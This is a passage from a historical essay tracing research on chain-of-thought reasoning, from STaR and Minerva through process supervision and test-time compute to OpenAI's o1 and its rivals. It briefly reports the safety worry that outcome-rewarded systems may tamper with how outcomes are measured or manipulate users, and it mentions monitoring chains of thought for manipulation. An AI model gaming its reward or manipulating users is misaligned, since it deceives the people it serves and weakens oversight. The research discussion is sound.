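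On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 about 30 times its size, which other researchers had fine-tuned on answers alone. On GSM8K, GPT-J's score more than tripled, but it still got nine problems in ten wrong. It had found usable chains for only 28.7% of the training problems, and hints accounted for just half a percentage point of that.

The third test was addition, in the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues. GPT-J at first solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without steps. The method did not work on the older and smaller GPT-2, even for arithmetic, because GPT-2 produced too few correct chains to learn from.

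Zelikman and colleagues explained how their method relates to policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose the model reads a question *x*, writes a chain *r* and gives an answer *a*, and the right answer is *y*. The reward is 1 if *a* equals *y* and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward *J*, and the direction in which to change the weights to increase it, are:

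```
J  = Σ E[ 1(a = y) ]
∇J = Σ E[ 1(a = y) · ∇ log p(r, a | x) ]
```

The sum runs over the questions, and E is the average over the attempts the model might make. The last term is the change in weights that would make a particular chain and answer more probable. It is multiplied by the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the effect is the same as discarding the failed chains and fine-tuning on the rest. STaR only approximates this rule, because it takes the model's single most likely chain for each question instead of a random sample, and trains on the same batch several times. It also departs from the rule when it uses hints, since those chains come from a model that has seen the answer.

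By March 2022, a university group had published a working method for rewarding a language model when its reasoning led to correct answers, and had described the method's link to reinforcement learning. This was 30 months before OpenAI announced o1.

The January paper helped the Stanford group directly by supplying its ten CommonsenseQA examples, which the group used after correcting a wrong answer and tidying the explanations. But Zelikman and colleagues credit the training method to Expert Iteration, a 2017 reinforcement learning technique in which a program repeatedly learns to imitate its own best results. Stanislas Polu, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and others had already applied that technique to formal proofs, which a computer can check. Somebody who knew their work and the scratchpad paper could probably have developed STaR without Google's prompts.

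STaR also drew on both academic and industrial research, since Yuhuai Wu, one of its two lead authors, worked at both Stanford and Google. That October, Huang and colleagues combined STaR with voting. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they had a model improve itself without an answer key by training it on reasoning chains whose answers matched its own majority answer. Huang's co-authors included Xuezhi Wang, who led the voting paper, and Shixiang Shane Gu, who co-wrote the "step by step" paper.

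Researchers still build on STaR. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) starts from it to teach models longer reasoning that includes searching among alternatives. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main baseline and notes that it often makes a model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether the model is right. However, *AdaSTaR* (2025) recounts that many successors have dropped the hints and instead sample several chains per question. The Stanford group had found that more varied sampling made GPT-J worse because it produced more right answers with bad reasoning. Stronger models probably made such sampling more useful.

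### Minerva and the forecasts for MATH

In June 2022 Google showed how well a much better model could do when it wrote out its steps. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. All fourteen authors worked at Google Research. Five had co-written the scratchpad paper, and another was Yuhuai Wu.

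Minerva's most surprising result was on MATH, a set of about 12,000 competition problems for school pupils. Of the university students who tried 20 of the problems for the MATH paper, one who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best published score for a language model before Minerva was 6.9%. In the summer of 2021, forecasters competing for prizes predicted that the record would reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and pass 50% only in 2025. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022.

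In *Minerva*, a post to a chat group on automated theorem proving, Wu (2022) listed this result first among the model's achievements and noted that forecasters had expected it in 2025. The prizes for those forecasters were small, but a second, well-paid group had done little better, giving a score above 50.3% only about a one-in-four chance even by 2026.

The surprise had several causes, and results for different models help to separate them:

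| Model | Weights | MATH, one answer | MATH, majority vote | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 1.5% | Not reported | 4.1% | Not reported |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 4.4% | Not reported | 33.0% | Not reported |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | Not reported | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
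| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

The largest PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH with four worked solutions in its prompt, so a huge model and chain-of-thought prompting were not enough to beat the forecast of 12.7%. Training on mathematical text added about 25 percentage points, and voting added nearly 17 more. The text came from scientific papers and from web pages that kept their formulas, which earlier collections had often stripped out. With this training, the smallest Minerva outscored a PaLM more than 60 times its size on MATH. On GSM8K, which tests simpler arithmetic, the extra text raised the largest model's score by only about 2 points.

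Model size contributed less. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion weights added 6 points to Minerva's score for a single answer. This may understate the effect of size, because the larger model trained on only a quarter as much mathematical text as the smaller one. Steinhardt, whose research group had commissioned the original forecasts, identified much the same causes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

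Nobody reported how Minerva would have done on MATH without written steps, so the contribution of chains of thought is harder to measure, but it was probably large. Much of the extra training text consisted of derivations, which would be little use to a model that had to answer at once, and the voting was over answers reached by different chains. Written steps were probably necessary to reach the record 50.3%, but most of the gain from 8.8% came from combining them with better data and repeated sampling.

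The forecast would have failed even without Minerva. OpenAI's latest public model, davinci-002, scored 19.1% when Google's researchers tested it. Forecasters in 2021 had seen only low scores and had little reason to expect several improvements at once. They adjusted quickly, and according to *AI forecasting two years in*, the best MATH score in June 2023 was slightly below what Steinhardt expected, at the 41st percentile of his new forecast. By January 2025 the record was 94.8%, which settled Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

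Minerva's results also showed how much room was left for training on a model's own reasoning. When the 62-billion-weight model made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt had the right answer 84.5% of the time. Some of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and after estimating how many, Lewkowycz and colleagues put the share of problems with a sound solution at more than 68%. Majority voting found the right answer for only 43.4%. The model was already producing many good solutions that majority voting missed. Training could make such solutions more likely, but the Minerva team did not try this.

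### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

In November 2022 DeepMind applied STaR's method to a much stronger model. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) investigated whether rewarding a model for the right answer was enough (outcome supervision), or whether people had to supply or check the steps (process supervision). All nine authors worked at DeepMind, and they built on STaR, OpenAI's verifiers and Google's prompting and voting papers.

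"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" (2022) used GSM8K and a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers checked the final answers and had people look for mistakes in the steps of solutions that reached the right answer. They also trained two verifiers to score solutions after every step. The outcome verifier learned only from whether the final answer was right. The process verifier learned from human labels marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

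Each system in the table made 96 attempts at a problem and chose among them:

| Training | Choice of answer | Right answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five worked examples in the prompt | Vote | 58.5% | Not reported |
| Reward for right answers (STaR without hints) | Vote | 76.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Vote | 77.7% | 11.4% |
| Reward from the outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 86.2% | 5.5% |
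| Human solutions, then reward from the outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 87.3% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reward from the process verifier | Process verifier | 87.1% | 3.8% |

Rewarding right answers worked almost as well as training on thousands of written solutions, and it required only the final number for each problem. When the model gave a single answer per problem instead of taking a vote among several, the reward raised its score from 45.7% to 63.6%. GPT-J had reached 10.7% with STaR, and Uesato and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their better starting model.

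The weakness was in the reasoning, which contained a mistake in about one in five right answers from the model rewarded only for its final answers. This estimate is rough, falling to 7.9% if both human checkers had to agree on a mistake and rising to 31.7% if one was enough. For example, one problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the right answer, 12.

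Using the outcome verifier's scores as a reward nearly removed the problem, even though the verifier was trained without any judgements of individual steps. Its scores agreed with human judgements 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the right-or-wrong labels used to train it. Recognising a sound step was probably easier for the verifier to learn than working out the final answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold in other fields, where bad reasoning is less likely to spoil the result.

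They were interested in the question partly because of AI safety. A system rewarded only for outcomes may find strategies that people can't understand, or interfere with how the outcomes are measured. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might try to make users easier to please. Judging each step by itself removes the reward for such long-range effects. OpenAI pursued step-by-step judgement on a larger scale the next year.

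DeepMind's paper gave safety researchers a reason to supervise reasoning steps, but it also offered evidence that training on correct final answers was nearly enough for accuracy. A laboratory reading it in 2022 could see that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked with a good model. It had little reason to hurry, though, because rewarding correct answers added only about two points to a model already fine-tuned on human solutions. DeepMind might have reached these results without STaR, since its researchers had used related methods to train game-playing systems in 2017. But STaR, a Stanford paper from eight months earlier, gave it a ready-made version for language models.

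### Thinking between the words

All this work relied on questions with known answers. In March 2024, the Stanford group tried to do without them in *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), training a model to write short thoughts while reading ordinary web text. Four of the six authors were at Stanford and two at a company called Notbad AI. They presented the work as an extension of STaR and cited the papers by Nye, Wei and Kojima as evidence that written reasoning helps.

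After each token of the text, the model writes several alternative thoughts, each a few tokens long. It then predicts the next few tokens of the real text. A thought earns a reward if it makes those tokens more probable than the average thought at that point does. Any document can be used for training because its own text supplies the correct answers. In one example, about making magnesium nitride, a thought about the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen helps the model predict that the next step is to heat the metal.

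The researchers used Mistral 7B, a free model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, without any practice on the test questions. Longer thoughts produced larger gains. But Wang and Zhou had got a higher GSM8K score from the same model just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, although their set-up differed. The two methods can work together. With that prompt and a vote among eight answers, the trained model scored 47.7% on 128 GSM8K problems, compared with 40.6% for the original model.

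Quiet-STaR also required a lot of computation, because the model had to write many hidden tokens for every visible one and could not choose to think only when it would help. On average the thoughts hardly improved its predictions, because most words in a text are either easy to guess or impossible to work out. A later version, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), was designed to reduce the computation by gradually training the model to do without the written thoughts. The method DeepSeek published for R1 was closer to the original STaR, with one chain of thought per attempt and a check on the answer.

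Both Stanford papers used free models with 6 or 7 billion weights, while the best results in the 2022 Google and DeepMind papers came from models with 70 billion to 540 billion. The university researchers could publish their ideas, but they needed someone else's model to show how well those ideas worked.

### Spending more computation on the answer

In August 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of test-time compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, testing a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH. Snell, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, where his three co-authors were based. The team built more on research on verifiers than on the prompting papers, and treated STaR as one way to improve a model's first attempt.

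They compared two ways to use the extra computation. One was to fine-tune the model to revise its answers, using its earlier attempts to improve the next. The other was to search through possible solutions, with a verifier scoring each step so that the system could drop unpromising solutions early.

The better choice depended on the difficulty of the question. Revision worked best on easy questions, since the first attempt was usually close. Harder questions also needed some fresh attempts, or a search. The usual approach is to make many independent attempts and choose the best. Using the best method for each level of difficulty matched that approach with as little as a quarter of the computation. This figure is generous, because the researchers judged difficulty by making 2,048 attempts at each question and didn't count the computation this took.

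On questions the smaller model sometimes got right, extra computation when answering could make it better than a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The comparison counts the computation used for both training and answering, so it favours the smaller model most when people will ask relatively few questions. On the hardest questions, extra attempts hardly helped, and using the computation for a larger model worked better.

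The methods had other weaknesses. Heavy search sometimes found bad solutions that the verifier scored highly, such as ones that repeated empty steps or stopped after one or two. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so something else had to pick the best attempt. OpenAI's published step labels were little use for training a verifier for PaLM 2, probably because a different model had written the solutions, so Snell and colleagues made their own training data. They estimated whether a step was good by having the model finish the solution many times from that point, which needed no human labels.

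Later comparisons support the main finding. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best method depends on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. With the right method, a model with 1 billion weights could beat one with 405 billion on MATH problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open models and found that none was always best.

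The paper by Snell and colleagues appeared the month before OpenAI announced o1, too late to have contributed much to it. Snell and colleagues still relied on a separate verifier and special training to get a model to check and revise its work, because ordinary models did this badly even when asked. They expected future models to learn these skills directly.

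## OpenAI's path to o1

In August 2024, Snell and colleagues predicted that future models would learn to check and revise their own work. Weeks later, OpenAI announced o1, which did. OpenAI's researchers have since described the years before o1 in several interviews, but have never explained the training method in any detail. They gave these interviews after o1 had succeeded, so they may remember expecting its success more than they did at the time.

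### Work on reasoning before 2022

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives the earliest dates. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he recalls that the company was starting to experiment with test-time compute in 2020, when it had trained GPT-3 but not yet released it. He says it began to develop reasoning seriously in 2021, after the staff who founded its rival Anthropic had left.

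Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the GSM8K paper and later helped lead the o1 project, gives a more specific starting point. In *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Kaiser (2025) recalled plotting GSM8K scores against model size some time after GPT-3. The models reached about 35%. Extending the curve suggested that reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of weights, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had, and the internet did not hold enough text to train such a model. According to Kaiser, the researchers therefore looked for a way to make models more powerful that did not rely only on size, and this led them to reasoning models.

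The curve sounds like the one in the GSM8K paper, which Cobbe and colleagues published three months before Google's chain-of-thought paper. Kaiser's account omits that OpenAI's answer to the problem in 2021 was a verifier. But it shows that the company had its reason for wanting an alternative to larger models before Google published.

A third account comes from Noam Brown, who built poker-playing programs before joining OpenAI. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast, Brown describes a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. Brown told him that superintelligence was a long way off because language models had no general way to reason, and that finding one would take years. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought finding it might not be that hard.

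Brown did not know then that Sutskever and others were already working on the problem with reinforcement learning, with some success. After joining, he read internal documents from 2021, 2022 and earlier in which Sutskever had set out where the work was going. The podcast's hosts mentioned a rumour that the project's code name was GPT-Zero, but Brown did not confirm it. He said the early work did not produce a reasoning model, but that later work built on it.

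These accounts agree that before January 2022 OpenAI wanted models that could reason. They don't establish that it was training models to reason in ordinary language by then. "Reasoning" could also mean searching for formal proofs, which Sutskever had worked on with Stanislas Polu, or using a verifier to choose among finished answers. McGrew remembers the whole plan being fairly obvious inside the company by 2020, which doesn't fit well with what his colleagues say. Ilge Akkaya, who had joined to work on robots and became one of o1's main contributors, said the path was not obvious to her for the longest time.

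### Step labels for competition mathematics

Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI around the spring of 2022, soon after Google's paper, and spent most of the next two and a half years trying to make its models better at maths. Alexander Wei, a MathGen member who, like Lightman, contributed to o1, told Scientific American in 2025 that MathGen is OpenAI's team for this kind of work.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., May 2023) revisited a comparison DeepMind had made six months earlier. DeepMind had found that judging every reasoning step gave about the same accuracy on GSM8K as judging only final answers. The OpenAI team used a stronger model, the base version of GPT-4, and the harder MATH problems. It also collected human judgements on 75,000 solutions, compared with DeepMind's 1,560.

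GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The model called the numerator *x*, wrote *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, and reached 5*x* = 6*x* − 14. A paid labeller marked each line as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first bad one. The labeller could see the correct answer, 14, but had no reference solution for comparison. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 such labels.

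Obvious mistakes would have taught the verifier little, so the researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained it about ten times as labels came in. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

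The trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these to score the whole solution:

```
score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
```

One doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. A ten-step solution with every step at 98% scores 0.82, but if one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training, choosing the best of up to 1,860 solutions for each problem. Minerva had set its record of 50.3% less than a year before. A verifier trained only on final answers did slightly better than a majority vote. The step verifier did much better than both, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from.

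Some MATH problems had probably been in GPT-4's training text. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on recent American school exams that GPT-4 could not have seen, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Final-answer verifier | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
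| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. The team therefore trained much smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step verifier in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to step labels showing where a solution went wrong. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label that only marks the answer wrong adds little information. They think DeepMind saw no difference because it had too few step labels.

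They also presented the result as good for safety, because the more accurate method also rewarded reasoning that a person had approved. They released the labels to encourage alignment research.

The paper stops just short of a reasoning model. The researchers trained a judge and used it to choose among finished solutions, as OpenAI had done in 2021. They wrote that using reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions was "a natural next step", but they intentionally left it out and gave no reason. OpenAI published nothing comparable on that step before it announced o1.

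Many of the same people worked on this paper and on o1, but Kaiser's later description of the training suggests a different method. He says that current reasoning models learn from outcome supervision, which is closer to Stanford's STaR than to 800,000 human labels. OpenAI may have used step labels as well, or at an earlier stage. But a rival that read the company's last detailed paper on mathematics and hired many labellers might have been copying a method that OpenAI soon needed less.

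### Q* and Strawberry

Jerry Tworek, another author of the GSM8K paper, led the o1 research overall. He had joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees. The reasoning project was called Q-Star, then Strawberry, then o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* and the notes to the interview that article draws on, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026).

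News of Q* (Q-Star) reached the press in November 2023. Brown told Latent Space that around October or November of that year, he became convinced OpenAI had conclusive signs of a new approach that would matter a great deal. The dates fit, but Brown did not say he meant the result behind the press reports. He remembers the progress as gradual, with weak signs leading to more attempts and then stronger signs.

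The team chose the name Strawberry because someone was eating a box of strawberries when they needed a name, according to Lightman in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. When people online began asking chatbots how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the team feared the name had leaked. As far as they know, it was a coincidence.

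In the same interview, the researchers say a model trained with a new method changed their minds. After "a bunch of fixes", it scored higher on their maths tests than any of the several special-purpose systems Lightman's group had built. Its chains of thought were also different. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach. Lightman had thought he would never see this from a model that only predicts one token after another.

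Brown and others had debated how to build such backtracking into a model and had tried several ideas. As a baseline, they let the model think for longer, and backtracking and self-correction appeared almost by themselves. Lightman recalls Brown suggesting longer thinking at several points in the project. Each time they tried it, the results improved, and Brown would look at them as if to ask why they hadn't done it already.

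Even then, some colleagues doubted that the result justified taking so much of the company's limited computing power from other projects. They also disagreed about what they had found. Many saw reinforcement learning as a way to learn more from scarce data, while Brown saw it as a way to use more computation per answer. In his 2025 talk, Kaiser still treated learning from less data as the main point.

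Brown describes a person who left OpenAI for a competitor after the discovery but before the announcement. This person thought colleagues were exaggerating the importance of Strawberry, and changed their mind only when o1 came out and the competitor reorganised its research around it. A confidentiality agreement would presumably have kept them from explaining the method, but they knew that OpenAI was betting on reasoning and did not think the bet worth copying.

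### Lessons from poker and Go

Brown's confidence came from his work on games. In *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) recounts how university teams competed each year to build the best poker program, mostly by training bigger ones. In 2015 his group's program at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost.

Brown told Latent Space that in poker, the card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy, letting the program consider its options before it acted helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Similarly, AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took about 30 seconds per move, and without that time it was noticeably worse than the best human players.

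None of this depended on chain-of-thought prompting. Brown was making the argument to Sutskever before Google's paper appeared in January. If Google had kept the paper private, people with this background would still have wanted language models to think before answering.

Games were less help with how to do it. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations to see which moves tend to win. The method suits Go but not poker, where players can't see each other's cards, and it has no obvious equivalent for an open question in English. o1 writes a chain of thought instead. Among the sources OpenAI could have drawn on, only its own GSM8K paper, the scratchpad paper and the prompting papers of 2022 showed language models benefiting from written steps.

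### Who worked on o1

Readers can use OpenAI's list of contributors to trace people from earlier papers to o1. The list names 21 "foundational contributors" to the research, then leaders, core contributors and many others.

| Earlier paper | Where most of its authors worked | Authors on the o1 list |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and verifiers, October 2021 | OpenAI | At least six, including Cobbe, Kosaraju, Kaiser and Tworek |
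| Scratchpads, November 2021 | Google | David Dohan |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | Google | Jason Wei |
| STaR, March 2022 | Stanford | None |
| "Let's think step by step", May 2022 | University of Tokyo | None |
| Flan-PaLM, October 2022 | Google | Hyung Won Chung and Jason Wei, among others |
| Rewarding answers or steps, November 2022 | DeepMind | Francis Song and Jonathan Uesato |
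| Step labels for MATH, May 2023 | OpenAI | Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe, Sutskever and Bowen Baker |

The largest groups are from OpenAI's own mathematics papers. Four of the 21 foundational contributors wrote the 2023 paper on step labels, and its acknowledgements list another four, including Song, who had co-written DeepMind's comparison.

The list also shows that OpenAI gained much of Google's experience by hiring its researchers. Jason Wei and Chung, both foundational contributors, had trained PaLM on written chains of thought for Flan-PaLM. Wei joined OpenAI in early 2023, after the reasoning project had started but before the signs that convinced Brown. He would have brought practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which training attempts had failed.

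Publication may have helped here indirectly, since the January paper made Wei well known, and a company looking for someone who understood chains of thought would have known to approach him. Keeping the paper private might have made such a hire less likely. But Google would also have had to retain its staff, because people who change employers take much of what they know with them.

The list is limited evidence because it gives no joining dates and doesn't describe each person's work. Uesato, for example, appears only under the safety evaluations, which doesn't show that he worked on the training. STaR could still have influenced o1 even though none of its authors are listed, because anyone at OpenAI could read the paper.

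### How much OpenAI owed to the 2022 papers

The best evidence that OpenAI depended on the 2022 papers would be internal documents from that time, such as a research plan that changed in the weeks after Google's paper or a record of the first experiment it prompted. Testimony like Kojima's account of how the January paper led to his own would be almost as good. No OpenAI researcher has given a comparable account of o1 in these interviews, and the documents that Brown read are not public.

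McGrew comes closest to crediting published work. Explaining why OpenAI committed itself to reasoning, he told Sequoia Capital that "we began to see, you know, glimmers of this publicly", and mentioned thinking step by step. He then turned immediately to the idea that a model could learn to guide its own chain of thought instead of copying how people write out their thinking. He named no paper or date. His examples sound like the work of 2022, and he seems to mean that it encouraged people who were already interested. But later in the interview he recalled reading academic papers and thinking that the researchers had rediscovered something OpenAI had found long before.

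Lightman and colleagues cite the scratchpad paper and both 2022 prompting papers in their first sentence, but this shows only that they knew the work, as everyone in the field did by 2023. Their method is more informative because it combines Google's few-shot prompting with STaR's filtering step, inside OpenAI's own training process. To teach GPT-4 to write one step per line, they put a few worked solutions in its prompt, had it solve MATH's training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned it on those. They say this was meant only to teach the format. They could have bought or written formatted solutions instead, so the 2022 papers probably did little more than save them some trouble.

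Kaiser's talk has a smaller trace of the same influence. To explain a chain of thought, he used a problem about a man called Roger who has five balls and buys more, apparently a half-remembered version of the tennis-ball example in Google's paper. Google's way of explaining the idea had become the standard one, even for Kaiser, who had worked on written solutions before Google published.

The dates count against all this, because the GSM8K paper had shown in October 2021 that written steps help, so OpenAI did not need to learn this from Google. But OpenAI hadn't reported that a large model would write good steps after seeing a few examples, or that the benefit grew with model size. Google's results made a stronger case for building on written steps in ordinary language, and some of them used OpenAI's own models. It is plausible that these results led people at OpenAI to move away from verifiers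 and special-purpose systems and towards training the chain of thought itself. It is also plausible that the GSM8K team would have made this change without them, since rewarding a model for good solutions is a short step from judging its solutions, and Nye and colleagues had proposed it in print in 2021.

OpenAI's secrecy about o1's training makes it hard to choose between these possibilities. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked how o1 works, Akkaya said only that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to think. Brown compared revealing the model's full chains of thought to giving away its weights. Outsiders don't know where o1's first long chains of thought came from. If OpenAI got them by prompting GPT-4 with worked examples, Google's technique helped produce o1. If OpenAI paid mathematicians to write them, as it had paid people to write the GSM8K solutions, or if they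 emerged from reinforcement learning alone, the 2022 papers may have done no more than encourage OpenAI.

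## The o1 announcement and how quickly rivals matched it

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the first results that convinced the company it could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023. OpenAI kept the results private for more than a year. The press reported on an OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, but no other company had released a reasoning model when OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Five other companies released one within the next 19 weeks.

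OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on the day of the announcement. Rivals found out that reasoning models worked, read roughly how OpenAI had trained one, and got to try it all at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI described the training only in general terms. It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to think productively using its chain of thought, and that the process needed little data. It also said the model had learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when stuck.

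Two graphs were more useful to a competitor. They plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard US school mathematics contest, against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and against the computation spent on answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both. The computation axes were logarithmic, so each further gain meant multiplying the computation, but a rival could see that OpenAI had not reached a ceiling with either use of it.

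The scores showed how much was at stake:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one answer | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science), one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

The main text of the announcement reports a slightly higher AIME score for GPT-4o, 12%. When OpenAI had o1 write 1,000 answers to each AIME problem and used a learned scoring function to pick one, o1 scored 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15. That score would put it among the top 500 students in the United States. At first, the public could use only o1-preview.

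OpenAI also published several of o1-preview's chains of thought on difficult problems. They showed the model checking its earlier steps and changing its approach, which earlier models rarely did.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI did not name the algorithm, explain how it rewarded the model, or describe the training questions. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model.

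OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the chains: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring them. For example, it might want to check a chain for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring required the model to write its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the chains to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users unfiltered chains.

The June 2026 essay *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* treats competitive advantage as OpenAI's real reason for hiding the raw chains of thought. A rival with those chains could train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation, without reproducing OpenAI's reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still concerned about this risk in November 2026, when its *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented protecting exact reasoning traces as a safety measure, particularly against cyberattacks.

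OpenAI's researchers added little in public. Three of them gave a talk that the company posted on 4 October 2024. According to its summary, the talk largely repeated the announcement's explanation that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems into smaller steps and correct errors.

### An expert's guess at the method

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who was training open models with reinforcement learning, tried to work out the rest that September in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. He expected the training to use a model that scored each step, like the verifier in OpenAI's 2023 paper on competition mathematics. He also guessed that when answering a user, o1 wrote several candidates for each step, scored them itself and continued from the best.

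There were good reasons to think so. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens, as much as Anthropic had charged for its largest model at launch, and $60 per million output tokens, including hidden ones. Lambert doubted that o1 was bigger than GPT-4o, so the price suggested that it was doing extra work for each token it showed. To produce its graph of accuracy against answering time, OpenAI also seemed to need a setting it could adjust, such as the number of candidates. Ordinary language models usually stuck to their mistakes, so a model that recovered from its own probably had something to score its steps.

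An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a single model, not a system of several parts. Lambert took this seriously but suspected it left something out.

He expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than one of ChatGPT had been. He thought that OpenAI had probably paid skilled people to write long chains of reasoning, and that only a few organisations could afford to generate enough attempts for the reinforcement learning.

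DeepSeek published a much simpler method four months later, with no scores for individual steps and no search. It showed that a company could match o1 without either, though Lambert may still have been right about how o1 was trained, which remains secret. A team that had followed his interpretation would have begun by collecting step labels it didn't need. OpenAI's description therefore didn't fully explain how to build such a model, even to an expert who had read everything the company had released.

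### Ten weeks to the first rival

These are the first reasoning models that other large developers released, all of them named in *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, in order of release:

| Date | Model | Developer | Weeks after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ | Alibaba | 11 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 |
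| End of December 2024 | GLM-Zero | Zhipu | 16 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 19 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 23 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 |

Four of the first five developers were Chinese. Google had published much of the early research on chains of thought and had far more computing power than DeepSeek, but it took a month longer.

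DeepSeek's preview did better than o1-preview on competition mathematics, about as well on programming and worse on other tasks. It also showed users its whole chain of thought. But o1-preview was much weaker than the full o1, whose scores OpenAI had already published, so DeepSeek had matched only part of what OpenAI had announced.

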